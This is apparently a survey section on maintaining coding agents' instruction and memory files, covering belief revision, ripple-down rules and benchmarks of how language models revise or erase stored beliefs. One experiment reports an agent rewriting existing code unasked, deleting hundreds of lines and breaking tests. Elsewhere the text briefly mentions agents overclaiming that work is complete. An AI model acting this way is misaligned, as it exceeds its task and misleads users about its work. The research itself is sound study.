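Stronger maintainers wrote longer lists:

| Maintainer | Excess without comments | Excess with comments | Change in requirements met |
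|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | −3% | −1.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 207% | 18% | +2.9 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 572% | 221% | +8.3 points |

Chakrabarti concludes that stronger models gain more from comments. That is true in percentage points, and only Opus 5's performance improved by too much to attribute to chance. But even with comments, Opus 5's lists were more than three times the reference size. Proportionally, comments removed all of Haiku's excess but only about 60% of Opus's. These figures come from one run on 64 small tasks, so the pattern may not hold for larger files.

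### A small test on real files

Chakrabarti also tested comments on 11 real instruction files that their human or agent maintainers had later rewritten completely. Claude Opus 5.5 read each project's history up to the rewrite and wrote a comment for every instruction. Claude Sonnet 5 then pruned the old file once with these comments and once without. Claude Haiku 4.5 used each version on 37 tasks taken from later commits, and two other models judged how well it followed the instructions that the maintainers had kept.

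| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| After the maintainers' own rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned without comments | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned with comments | 92.4 | 44.2% |

With comments, Sonnet 5 deleted almost three times as much as without them, and the share of instructions the executor followed rose by 6.6 percentage points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.003). But the gain was only about two points compared with leaving the file alone.

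It is also unclear whether the reasons produced the gain, because Sonnet 5 received advice from a stronger model along with them. For each instruction, Opus 5.5 wrote down why it existed, how it had fared since, and what a maintainer should do next. Still, the test suggests that a model can recover useful information about old instructions from a project's history, which matters because most existing files contain no reasons.

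### Spreading doubt along dependency links

Comments explain single instructions. PACMI, the system from Wang and colleagues, uses its links between entries to pass on the effects of a change, much as Doyle's system does. The difference is that PACMI gives each entry one of four states instead of two:

- **Active:** the agent can rely on it now.
- **Needs verification:** something it depends on has changed.
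- **Historical only:** it is mainly useful for questions about the past.
- **Superseded:** newer evidence has replaced it.

PACMI marks entries that new evidence directly replaces as superseded, then follows the links from them. It marks any entry that a changed entry supports as needing verification, and any decision that used a changed entry as historical only. In the example file, the four-minute timing would supersede E3, and a "supports" link from E3 to E7 would mean that E7 needs verification. PACMI keeps all the text and uses these labels to rank search results. A separate step checks whether a question contains an outdated assumption and, if so, adds the correction to the prompt.

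For instructions, PACMI's label "needs verification" is better than Doyle's "out", because the person who set the daily limit may have had reasons that nobody recorded. But PACMI handles entries with several reasons less well, because it marks an entry as soon as one of its supports fails, whereas Doyle's system first checks whether another justification still holds.

Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 cases with three questions each: one about the current state, one with an outdated assumption, and one about the past. PACMI answered 99% correctly (three errors), compared with 90% (29 errors) for the best alternative, a system based on A-MEM. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. It came entirely from the questions with an outdated assumption, where PACMI scored 97% and the alternative 71%. The same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, wrote and graded the answers.

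The result is weak evidence for dependency links because the researchers supplied the links by hand and the competing systems didn't have them. Also, when the researchers stopped states from spreading along the links, errors rose only from three to 11, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.057). Turning off the check for outdated assumptions had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy to 83%.

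Spreading had little chance to improve the answers in this test, because each case had only six old entries. The answering model nearly always saw the new evidence and could often work out the consequences itself. Every entry downstream of a change was also supposed to change state, so the test couldn't show whether PACMI casts doubt on entries that are still valid. Larger stores with several reasons per entry would be a better test.

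Wang and colleagues say that finding the links in existing text remains an unsolved problem. An agent could avoid much of that problem by recording a link when it writes an entry, while the reason is still in its context window.

### When the recorded reason is wrong or out of date

The reason a model records for an entry may be wrong. One of Chakrabarti's examples contains an instruction to use the letter "e" exactly eight times. The reason given in its comment is that a response with eight e's had failed, which is evidence against the instruction. Earlier maintainers had ruled out counts of 6, 7, 10 and 15. The letter wasn't specified in the complaint, so the maintainers may have been counting the wrong one.

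A wrong reason can be worse than none, because it can seem to justify deleting an entry that is still needed. Suppose the team's lead set the ten-minute limit in E4 because a shared machine is free only for short periods, but the agent records that the limit is meant to prevent delays. A later agent that sees no delays might delete E4. In an early version of the comment experiment, lists were larger with free-form notes than with none, because later maintainers kept building on guesses that had already failed.

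The fixed pattern offers some protection because it separates evidence from interpretation. The maintainer must quote the failure word for word and state what would prove the guess wrong. In an ordinary memory file, the agent can do the equivalent by quoting the user's correction and labeling its own inferences. A comment on E5 could read "The logger was broken in May. Delete this when the logger works." An agent can check whether the logger works and so tell when the entry is outdated, even if it misunderstood why the logger broke.

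Reasons also become outdated. As Chakrabarti points out, programmers have long had trouble with comments that no longer match the code they describe. If the comment on E7 repeats the figure of 40 minutes instead of referring to E3, someone has to correct the figure in two places when the suite speeds up. With a reference, only E3 needs correcting, and a truth maintenance system can then update the entries that depend on it.

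The comment experiments don't show how well recorded reasons survive such changes, because the hidden requirements never changed. Chakrabarti also warns that automatic deletion will sometimes remove instructions whose reasons still hold, and recommends involving a person in deletions and excluding instructions that matter for safety. Under that rule, the agent could flag E7 as soon as E3 changes, and a person would decide whether to delete E7.

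## Revising instructions and their exceptions

Belief revision theory was designed for statements, but most lines in an instruction file are instructions. Applying the theory to them depends on three premises:

1. An instruction amounts to a statement about what the agent does.
2. Two instructions conflict when the matching statements are inconsistent.
3. Resolving the conflict means giving up one of the entries.

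If all three premises held, contraction and revision would work for instructions exactly as they do for beliefs. Each is a useful approximation but fails in some ordinary cases.

### Where instructions differ from beliefs

**Truth.** If the agent skips the tests once, it has broken E1, but the instruction still stands. An agent that treated E1 as the belief "The agent runs the full suite before every commit" should then drop it, because the statement is now false.

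Logicians can avoid this problem by writing a rule as a pair, a condition and what the rule requires under that condition, so that E1 becomes (commit, run the full suite). In *AGM Contraction and Revision of Rules*, Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre (2016) applied AGM theory to sets of such pairs, replacing classical consequence with *input/output logic*, which determines what the rules require in a given situation. Their results suggest that the theory of belief bases, including two of Hansson's representation theorems, generally carries over to rules, though the theory of belief sets carries over much less well.

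The Recovery postulate, for example, can hold in a version called basic output, which allows reasoning by cases, but not in one called simple-minded output. Suppose a team drops the requirement to test documentation-only commits. E1 implies that requirement, so the team must drop E1 too, but it can keep a rule for all other commits. If the team later reinstates the requirement, the two rules together cover every commit. With basic output, an agent can then conclude that any commit needs the tests, which restores E1. With simple-minded output, an agent can't draw that conclusion if it doesn't yet know which kind of commit it will make.

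E1 and E6 can be written as the ordinary conditionals "If the agent commits, it runs the suite" and "If the agent commits only documentation, it doesn't run the suite". These are consistent in classical logic, but together they imply that the agent never commits only documentation, which isn't the intent of E6. A program that checks instructions for conflicts therefore has to consider the situations in which they apply together.

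Deleting E1 would leave code untested, and deleting E6 would add 40 minutes to every typo correction. Most people would keep both and treat E6 as an exception. *Normative Change* (Maranhão, Casini and colleagues, 2022) describes an operation called *refinement*, which replaces a rule with a narrower version. Refining E1 would give "Run the full suite before every commit that changes more than documentation". Contracting a belief base can't produce this line, because contraction only deletes whole entries.

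Courts face the same choice. In Brazil, police need a search order to access property and an interception order to access communications, and messages stored on a phone could count as either. According to Maranhão and colleagues, one Brazilian court treated them as communication in 2014 and as stored data in 2016. In a similar case in 2014, the US Supreme Court instead made an exception to police search powers for the digital content of phones. Maranhão and colleagues point out that such an exception affects other rules less than changing what counts as communication or property, because many rules depend on those categories.

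### Descriptions worded as commands

E1 is a rule, so nothing in the code could show that it is wrong. E5, "Report progress with print()", is also phrased as a rule, but it mainly describes how the project reported progress when the entry was written. When the code changes, a description like this becomes false but still reads as an instruction.

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives examples from large projects. After Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, a file for agents still listed version 18 for 13 days. In OpenAI's Codex repository, for 24 days an AGENTS.md file contained an instruction to update a document that no longer existed.

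To find out what agents do in such cases, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects with working code and passing tests. In each one, the code consistently followed one set of conventions and the instruction file specified another. The agents had to add a feature, which meant choosing between the two sets four or five times, for example on whether to use print or logging. Each of the 16 kinds of choice appeared in both directions, so a model's own preferences couldn't favour either source overall.

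Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI, running GPT-6 Sol, did every task twice under each of two conditions, for 320 runs in total. In one condition, the user's personal instruction file contained an extra sentence telling the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to point out each inconsistency in its final reply.

| | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
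|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the outdated file, without the sentence | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| Choices that followed the code, without the sentence | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| Choices that followed the code, with the sentence | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict, without the sentence | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs that reported the conflict, with the sentence | 80 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code, without the sentence | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
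| Runs that rewrote existing code, with the sentence | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 |

Without the sentence, 90.1% of choices across both agents followed the outdated file, and only 4.2% followed the code. With the sentence, 91.4% followed the code. Claude Code usually noticed the conflict and reported that the existing code broke the rules in CLAUDE.md, but it followed CLAUDE.md anyway.

Codex's rewrites did more damage. They removed a median of 198 lines from nine existing files, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of the 20 runs. With the sentence included, every run by both agents passed its tests.

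### Why one sentence had such a large effect

Xu and Wu attribute the results to how the two sources reach the model. The software delivers the instruction file in a user message, as something to obey, while the code arrives as tool output when the agent opens a file. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. An outdated description in the instruction file gets the same priority over the code. The extra sentence also arrives as an instruction, so an agent that follows the code is then obeying the user.

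This account correctly predicts that an agent will follow the file even after noticing the conflict. Emphasis doesn't seem necessary, since Claude Code adds text telling the model that it must follow the file exactly, while Codex adds no such text and followed the file more often. Asking for a report can't explain the change in Claude Code, which was already reporting almost every conflict.

But the experiment never varied how the file or the code reached the model. Agents might simply prefer an explicit request to a pattern they have to infer from examples. Putting the outdated line in a code comment, so that it arrived as tool output, would help separate the two explanations.

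### When the code should not win

In all 40 projects the file was the outdated source, so following the code was always right. In other situations the extra sentence would be the wrong rule:

- **A planned change.** A team decides to replace print() with the logger, writes "Use the logger" in its file and converts the code gradually. Until most of the code has changed, an agent that follows existing conventions will keep adding print().
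- **A rule that the code breaks.** If the file forbids passwords in the source code and an old module contains one, the module needs fixing.
- **Code that an outdated entry produced.** Suppose agents have followed E5 in twenty files. If someone then replaces E5 with "Use the logger", the sentence would make agents copy the mistake that the new line was supposed to end.

The request to report inconsistencies gives a person a chance to catch these errors, but only after the agent has written the code. A better rule would probably be to follow the code when a line in the file describes it, and to follow the line when it sets a requirement or a goal. Xu and Wu similarly suggest to model makers that models should learn to check descriptions against the code. Until then, maintainers could word the lines differently. "The code currently uses print()" is plainly a description, and "New code uses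 the logger, though older files still use print()" doesn't conflict with the older code.

### Repealing a law

The extra sentence changed which source took priority without changing the outdated file. Lawyers often settle conflicts the same way, by ranking rules instead of deleting them. *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic* (Alchourrón and Makinson, 1981) explains how such a ranking can resolve contradictions in a legal code and settle what a repeal removes when the code alone doesn't determine this.

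Maranhão and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a code that contains two rules:

- Brasilia is the capital of Brazil.
- The federal administration must be in the capital.

A legislature then enacts a third rule, that the administration must be in Rio de Janeiro. The new rule is consistent with each of the old rules alone, but together they imply that the administration must be in Brasilia. The legislature could keep the first rule, the second or neither. If it had ranked one above the other, the choice would be clear. These alternatives are like the remainders of a belief base, and the ranking serves as the selection function.

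Repealing a law normally affects only what happens afterward, so whatever people did under it stands. Annulling a law can cancel its effects from the day it was issued. Similarly, an agent might update a belief because the world has changed, or correct one that was wrong from the start. If someone removes E5 because the logger works again, only new code needs to change at once, but if the logger was never broken, every file written under E5 needs another look.

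As with belief bases, how a legal code is written affects the result of later changes. Suppose one code protects everyone below the age of legal competence, which it sets at 14. A second code has the same rules plus a line that protects everyone under 14. Maranhão and colleagues show that the two codes are equivalent until a legislature raises the age of competence to 16. The first code then protects everyone under 16, but the second still has a line that mentions only 14, and lawyers may disagree about what that line means. A redundant entry in a memory file can cause the same problem.

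### Later, more specific or higher authority

Lawyers have three traditional tie-breakers for conflicting rules:

- **Later** (*lex posterior*): the newer rule prevails.
- **More specific** (*lex specialis*): the rule for narrower circumstances prevails.
- **Higher authority** (*lex superior*): the rule from the higher-ranking source prevails.

The rule that a newer law overrides an older one can conflict with the rule that a more specific law overrides a more general one. In one example from Maranhão and colleagues, an older law lets electricity companies use the land beside roads for their power lines. A new law lets the private operator of a federal road use that land commercially, which could include charging the electricity company. The new law takes priority by date, while the old one seems to take priority by specificity, because it covers only electricity companies. But the operator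 could reply that the new law is more specific, since it covers only roads under private operation. Each law is narrower in one respect, so the two sides can dispute which one the specificity rule favors.

*Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) describes a clash between authority and specificity. An immigrant in Italy applies to join the army under a 1992 law, and the army rejects him because of an article in the constitution. His lawyer accepts the facts and both rules, but argues that the 1992 law should prevail because it deals specifically with foreigners who join the army to gain citizenship. Maranhão and colleagues consider it clear that higher authority beats the other two tie-breakers. If so, the lawyer should lose.

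The same can happen in the example project. Suppose a developer wrote E6 in March and the team's lead wrote E1 in June:

| Tie-breaker | Which entry prevails for a documentation-only commit |
|---|---|
| Later | E1 |
| More specific | E6 |
| Higher authority | E1 |

Two of the three tie-breakers favour E1, but counting them would be a poor way to decide. The lead may have meant to abolish the exception, or may have been stating the general rule without thinking about documentation. An agent can't tell which, and should ask. In most instruction files it can't apply all three tie-breakers, because the entries have no dates or authors. Specificity is the only one it can judge from the wording, so treating a narrower instruction as an exception is a reasonable default when nothing else is known.

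### Changing priorities and keeping the rules

*Defeasible logic* makes this kind of priority precise. A defeasible rule supports its conclusion unless something defeats it. As Governatori and colleagues define it, and leaving aside rules that have no exceptions, a conclusion follows when:

- at least one rule for it applies, and
- every rule for the opposite conclusion either doesn't apply or is weaker than some rule for this conclusion that does apply.

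Suppose E1 supports running the suite before any commit, and E6, which is stronger, supports skipping it when only documentation changed. When a commit changes code, only E1 applies, so the agent runs the suite. When a commit changes only documentation, both apply and E6 overrides E1, so the agent skips the suite. Without a priority between them, neither conclusion would follow for the documentation-only commit. The conflict would remain, but unlike in classical logic, the agent could still use all its other rules.

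A duplicate of the general rule can stop an exception from working. If the file also contains E2 and nobody has ranked E6 above it, E2 still conflicts with skipping the tests. Anyone who adds an exception therefore has to rank it above every copy of the general rule, which is another reason to remove duplicates first.

Defeasible logic also has *defeaters*, which block a conclusion without supporting the opposite one. If E6 were a defeater, the agent could still run the tests for documentation but wouldn't have to, whereas if E6 is an ordinary rule, the agent should skip them. The words "Skip the tests" suggest an ordinary rule, but the author might have accepted either reading.

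Governatori and colleagues study what someone can achieve by changing only the priorities between rules. They have in mind citizens, who can't change the law but can argue about which rule prevails. An agent that may not edit its user's instructions is in a similar position. Reversing a priority is also easy to undo, because both rules are still there.

The method cannot change every conclusion, because some hold however the priorities are changed. Deciding whether a given change is possible is NP-complete, but as with belief revision, this is unlikely to be slow for a short file.

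Two familiar principles of belief revision, Recovery and the Levi identity, also fail. Suppose two arguments could each support a conclusion, but only the first currently has the priority it needs. Someone withdraws the conclusion by removing that priority. They could later restore the conclusion by putting the old priority back or by giving one to the second argument instead. The second choice leaves a different set of rules in force, which violates Recovery. The Levi identity fails for a similar reason. Governatori and colleagues note that recording each change solves the problem for Recovery, because people can then retrace their steps.

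Satisfying the AGM postulates doesn't guarantee a sensible result either. Governatori and colleagues cite earlier work on repeal and annulment in which an operation met all of them but its results made no legal sense.

### Ripple-down rules

Priorities require someone to compare rules across the whole file. *Ripple-down rules* avoid this by attaching each exception to the rule it corrects. *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* traces the method to years of maintaining GARVAN-ES1, an early medical expert system. Its maintainers noticed that experts justified their judgements rather than explaining how they had reached them, and that the justifications varied with the context. The designers concluded that a system should use knowledge "only in the context in which it is acquired", as the abstract of the 1992 paper *Ripple down rules* puts it.

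*Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (Brameld, Castro and colleagues, 2024) uses the method to train a program that directs emergency services in a simulated city after an earthquake. The program starts with a default rule that sets no goal for anyone. When it fails to respond to a firefighter buried under rubble, the trainer stops the simulation, supplies the right goal (dig the person out) and picks the feature that justifies it (the person is buried). The program adds this as an exception to the default and stores with it a copy of the firefighter's state, called a *cornerstone case*.

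When a rule later gives a wrong answer, the program shows the trainer the new case beside an old one that the rule handled correctly. The trainer only has to name the difference that matters, which becomes the condition of the next exception. If no existing rule covers a case, the program adds an alternative instead of an exception, and either way it never edits the old rules.

The example project could build its rules for testing in the same way, starting from a default of doing nothing special:

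1. The agent commits a change to the login code without running the tests, and users can't log in. The developer adds an exception to the default: before a commit, run the full suite. This is E1.
2. The agent corrects a spelling mistake in the documentation, and E1 makes it wait 40 minutes. The system shows the developer the login commit for comparison. The developer picks the difference, that only documentation changed, and adds E6 as an exception to E1.
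3. The agent changes a code example in the documentation and skips the tests because of E6. The example doesn't work. The system shows the spelling correction, and the developer adds an exception to E6 for documentation that contains code examples.

The result is a tree:

- **Default:** do nothing special.
  - **Except before a commit (E1):** run the full suite. *Case: the login change.*
    - **Except if only documentation changed (E6):** skip the tests. *Case: the spelling correction.*
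      - **Except if a code example changed:** run the full suite. *Case: the broken example.*

To use the tree, a program starts at the top, moves down whenever an exception applies, and follows the last rule it reaches. An exception always overrides the rule above it, so the rules need no separate ranking. A developer adds a rule only after a wrong or missing answer, so E2 would never enter the tree, because E1 already gives the right answer. The cases also serve as justifications, because a later maintainer can see which event led to each rule.

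The cases also protect against careless corrections. Paul Compton, Tri Minh Cao and Julian Kerr argue in *The Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004* (edited by Kang, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2004) that an expert who made the first rule too general may well make the correction too general. They therefore test each correction against the cases the old rule handled properly. If the developer in the second step had written "if the change is small" and the login change was also small, the system would have caught the mistake.

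### Maintenance in medical laboratories

The best evidence for the method comes from pathology, where laboratories use it to add comments that help doctors interpret test results. A set of slides from the University of New South Wales, *Ripple Down Rules*, summarises seven knowledge bases that pathologists built at one large private practice. The systems interpreted 6,302,456 cases, and the pathologists added 16,558 rules, about one for every 380 cases. Adding the rules took 353 hours, or 77 seconds per rule.

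*Experience with Ripple-Down Rules* (2005) gives similar totals for one laboratory over 29 months, or roughly 130 new rules a week. Digital changed about 60 rules a week in XCON and found the work increasingly hard, whereas the pathologists added theirs as a minor part of their normal duties. The comparison is loose because the pathologists' rules were spread over several knowledge bases, and each rule attached a comment to a report instead of taking part in a long chain of decisions. The figures also show only how quickly experts can add rules, not how good the rules are. The slides give an error rate, but with a question mark beside it.

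*Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (2011) reports, based on usage logs, that experts kept adding knowledge to the same knowledge base for years while the system was in use.

### Repetition and dependence on order

An exception applies only to the rule it is attached to. Suppose the tree also has a rule to run a security scan before every release. E6 doesn't stop the scan when a release changes only documentation, so the developer would have to repeat the condition under the scan rule. If the team later decides that configuration files count as documentation, someone has to change the condition in both places. The third exception in the tree also repeats the action in E1.

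The rules also depend on the order of events. If the spelling correction had come first, the default would have handled it properly and the developer would have added nothing. When the login change then went wrong, the system would have shown the spelling correction for comparison, and the developer would have written "If the commit changes code, run the full suite". This single rule replaces both E1 and E6, but it treats some new cases differently. For a commit that changes only a configuration file, the first tree requires the tests and the second doesn't.

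Old exceptions also stay in the tree after their reasons are gone. If the test suite comes to take only four minutes, E6 may no longer be worth keeping, but nobody will notice unless skipping the tests causes a visible mistake. The stored case at least shows that the original problem was a 40-minute wait.

For an agent, the biggest obstacle is that ripple-down rules, like other expert system rules, need a program to apply them in a fixed order, and a language model reading the tree as text doesn't do this. Such a program is easy to write for E1 and E6, because it can tell from the names of the changed files whether a commit affects only documentation. It could then give the model only the instruction that applies. For preferences and other entries that have to stay as text, the more practical part of the method is writing each exception directly under its rule, with the case that prompted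 it.

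## Whether language models revise consistently

A logic program contracts a belief base by computing the result, but when the memory is a file of ordinary sentences, a language model has to work out what a change affects and make the edits. The operators described earlier are therefore only as reliable as the model that carries them out.

### Tests based on belief revision theory

*AGM-Bench* (2026) tested seven models on 2,400 artificial reasoning scenarios, using the AGM postulates and Darwiche and Pearl's conditions for repeated revision. All seven usually accepted the new statement and stayed consistent. But they systematically changed more beliefs than they needed to, including ones unrelated to the new evidence. The basic postulates don't forbid this, so the benchmark has a separate test for it, called Preservation.

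When there were several revisions in a row, the models made two opposite errors. They kept relying on statements that the scenario had retracted, and they gave up beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. An agent using the example file and making the first error would still plan for a 40-minute test run after someone withdrew E3. An agent making the second might drop E6 as well.

Two models trained to reason at length, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, handled single revisions better than ordinary chat models, but their performance declined faster as revisions accumulated. Both date from January 2025, so newer models may do better.

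On an earlier benchmark, Belief-R, models struggled both to revise conclusions when they should and to keep them when they should not change. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, had about 30 models draw a conclusion and then gave them another premise, which sometimes undermined the conclusion and sometimes didn't. Models that were good at updating often did worse when no update was needed. The largest models tested, such as GPT-4 Turbo, are now old, but newer models tested on AGM-Bench still changed beliefs they should have kept. A fair test needs both kinds of case, because a model that always changed its conclusion would score very well if every case called for a change.

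### When a reason disappears

Suppose the team's lead writes "Commit as often as you like". This contradicts E7, "Commit at most once a day", so the agent can make a correction by replacing the old line with the new one.

If someone reports that the 40-minute figure in E3 was never reliable but gives no other figure, E7 loses that support, though nothing contradicts it. The agent should keep E7 if there is another reason for it, such as the reviewer's habit of reading commits once a day. Otherwise the agent has reason to drop E7 or ask about it, but not to believe that frequent commits are a good idea. A single edit can make both kinds of change, since correcting E3 to four minutes replaces E3 and removes the support for E7.

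Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested withdrawal directly. In their simplest task, a model must choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. For example, A might score 7, B 9 and C 5, and B has priority. The model chooses B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. The answer should still be B, because B also has the highest score. In a matching set of cases, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

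They also adapted three existing sets of reasoning problems. bAbI requires tracking changing situations, while FOLIO and ProofWriter require logical inference. They tested ten open-weight models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral and OLMo families. In the last two columns, the first figure is for immediate answers and the second is for answers after a short written explanation.

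| Task | Correct before the withdrawal | Correct when the answer should stay | Correct when it should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 100% | 46.7% / 74.5% | 93.1% / 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% / 79.8% | 56.4% / 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% / 53.5% | 81.3% / 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% / 41.2% | 42.3% / 58.4% |

On three of the four tasks, models were much worse at keeping an answer than at changing it. Some of the written explanations show why. After a candidate lost priority, the model excluded it altogether and compared only the other two, treating the loss of one reason for a conclusion as a reason against it.

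The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. On the priority task, Qwen3-14B kept the right answer in only 17.1% of cases, while the smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so in 91.1%, so size alone doesn't explain the failures.

Instructing five of the models to consider the remaining evidence helped only a little, raising accuracy on answers that should not change by an average of 3.2 percentage points. By contrast, one sentence in the user's instruction file was enough to make the coding agents discussed earlier follow the code instead of outdated instructions. Those agents could already follow either source and needed to know which had priority, whereas these smaller models seem to lack a reliable way to reassess the remaining evidence.

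Training was more effective. When Park and colleagues trained the five models on examples of each task, accuracy on answers that should stay the same rose by 32 to 53 points. But training on the priority task alone raised it by only 2 to 6 points on the other three, so the models may have learned the pattern of each puzzle. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026) examines when a model should update a belief, leave it alone or ignore new information. It found that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, also reduced failures by 70.9% on average.

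### Is a memory file like a logic puzzle?

These failures arguably carry over from the puzzles to real projects because the agent has to do the same thing in both. To decide what happens to E7 after E3 is removed, it must find the conclusions that used E3, look for other support for them and leave everything else alone. Real projects also have difficulties that the puzzles leave out, such as unstated dependencies and reasons that nobody wrote down.

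But an agent editing a file has some advantages over a model solving the puzzles. The withdrawn statement in a puzzle stays in the conversation and the model has to disregard it, while an agent can delete the line from its file so that a later session won't see it. An editing tool that replaces one line also leaves the other lines unchanged, so the agent can't lose E6 merely by failing to restate it. A program can list every changed line for a second model or a person to check, and the agent can try again if the result is wrong.

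These protections work well against unwanted edits but help much less when an entry should have changed and didn't. If the agent corrects E3 but overlooks E7, the list of changes will show no sign of the mistake.

Developers can test a memory system for both errors without writing logic puzzles. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (2026) describes a method of changing a system's memory and then checking its answers. In one case, a user who played tennis every Sunday switches to every other Sunday, and the system's answer has to change. In another, new information about one person's adoption process must not change the answer to a question about which instruments another person plays.

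### Tests on stored memory

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, tested withdrawal in long simulated conversations with agents that publish software, datasets and other objects. In a typical case, the agent checks a library and stores the result. The library passes because the model it uses passes, and the model depends on a valid signing key. Many sessions later, the user mentions that someone has revoked the key, and later still asks the agent to publish the library. When its memory stored facts separately, the agent published 62% of the objects that should have failed because of something they depended on.

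This is the opposite of the error in the priority task, where models gave up too much. In that task the withdrawal came immediately before the question, whereas here it was usually outside the context window. When the context window contained nothing about the failed object, agents that decided from memory alone published 645 of 657 affected objects. An agent that could read the whole store did better but still published 25%.

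The researchers' own system, Tether, records what each result depends on when the agent stores it. If anything in that chain later fails, Tether presents the result as unsettled and the agent checks it again. The share of bad objects published fell to 0.3%, and the agent made 37% fewer checks than one that verified everything. But when the dependencies were stated in a different session from the result, the share rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%. The test also has no equivalent of a second reason for E7, because an object passes only if everything it depends on passes.

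Longer chains of dependencies are harder even when the links are explicit. *RECON* (2026) tests systems on case files in which some conclusions depend on others. The best ordinary system answered 22.4% of the questions correctly, and a control that received the dependencies as a graph answered 54.6%. The control's accuracy fell from 100% for chains of three or four steps to 50% for chains of ten. E7 is one step from E3, so a short instruction file should be at the easy end of this range if someone records the link.

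Removing a fact on request is difficult for a related reason. In a case from *MemCut* (2026), a user asks an assistant to forget that their company hired a firm owned by the wife of the company's finance chief. The fact follows from four links, each of which appears in two messages. In kernel contraction, this gives the fact 16 kernels, or minimal sets of messages that imply it, and deleting both messages for any one link breaks all 16. With 20 candidate messages to choose from, the model deleted one message from each of two links, so the fact could still be derived. With 30 candidates, it could have broken a link but didn't select the right messages, and with 50 it succeeded.

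*HEAMS* (2026) tested requests to edit or erase memories in several existing systems. It counted a success only if the system answered correctly before the request and complied afterward. Without the first condition, an agent with no memory would pass 94% of the erasure tests. The best system, MilaMem, succeeded at 47% of erasures, Letta at 19%, and Mem0 and HippoRAG at none. Every system succeeded at fewer than 4% of the edits. These scores don't show whether a system failed to identify the memories a request affected or failed to rewrite them correctly.

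*MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured those two steps separately. Its simulated assistants store values calculated from a person's records, such as a list of "important contacts", which might mean everyone with a certain number of meetings in a recent period. The researchers then change or delete records, or change the definition. After a change of definition, a memory that never detected the change was right for 7.5% of the affected values. A memory that detected nearly every change and recalculated the values with Qwen3.5-9B was right for 6.7%.

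Four open-weight models recalculated at most 25% of such values correctly. Current large models did far better. When a model could see every record relevant to a definition, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right 94.4% of the time after records changed and Claude Opus 5.5 91.7%, compared with 36.8% for Qwen3.5-9B. Small models could close much of the gap by writing a program to do the calculation, but after deletions those programs sometimes returned values whose records no longer existed.

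Most lines in an instruction file are more like the simple facts in this test, such as an employer or an appointment. After records changed, Qwen3.5-9B restored 89.1% of these facts correctly, almost as many as exact recalculation did. A current large model can therefore probably rewrite E3 or E7 correctly once the entry is flagged as needing attention. Models are worse at finding the affected entries, and recorded dependencies help most with that step.

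### Whether a judge gives the same verdict twice

An agent that uses a judge to decide which entries to keep needs the judge to answer the same question similarly each time. Most research on this has had models choose the better of two answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) repeated 29 closely matched comparisons 50 times each. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) ran 500 comparisons twice with identical settings, and *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran several standard tests ten times. The last two studies set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero.

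| Source | Judge | How often verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Yagubyan | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini | 13.6% |
| Yorke | GPT-4.1 | 21.2% |
| Ayyagari | Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 5% |
| Ayyagari | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 to 10% |
| Ayyagari | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% |

The figures aren't strictly comparable because Yagubyan counted verdicts that differed from the majority, while Yorke counted any difference between two runs, which gives a higher number. In all three studies, the changes were concentrated in some comparisons, and many others got the same verdict every time. Total scores can hide these changes. In Yorke's test, the overall score moved by only about one point while more than a fifth of the individual outcomes changed.

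Newer judges that are asked more definite questions seem more consistent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged each of 774 agent reports eight times on whether it admitted that a review was incomplete. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the reports, and a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), a judge was asked twice whether a piece of reasoning contained false premises, and gave the same answer both times in 184 of 200 cases. That question is closer to checking a memory entry, though none of these studies had judges decide which stored entries to delete.

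Small rates of disagreement matter more for deletion than for scoring, because a deleted entry doesn't come back for the next review. Suppose a judge votes to keep a borderline entry such as E6 nine times out of ten. If it reviews the file ten times and a single vote is enough to delete the entry, the entry has a 35% chance of surviving. If deletion requires two votes in a row at the same review, the chance rises to 90%.

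Asking a model for a second judgment is more informative if the request isn't identical to the first. *Rehearse* (2026) has a judge compare each pair in both orders and abstain if the verdicts differ, which reduced the spread between runs from 5.1 to 1.7 points. *TRACE* uses one pass to propose memories that new evidence may have invalidated and another to check each proposal against the original observations. The second pass rejects proposals in which the memory and the evidence merely share a topic, so talking about trains doesn't invalidate a travel plan, though a new destination can.

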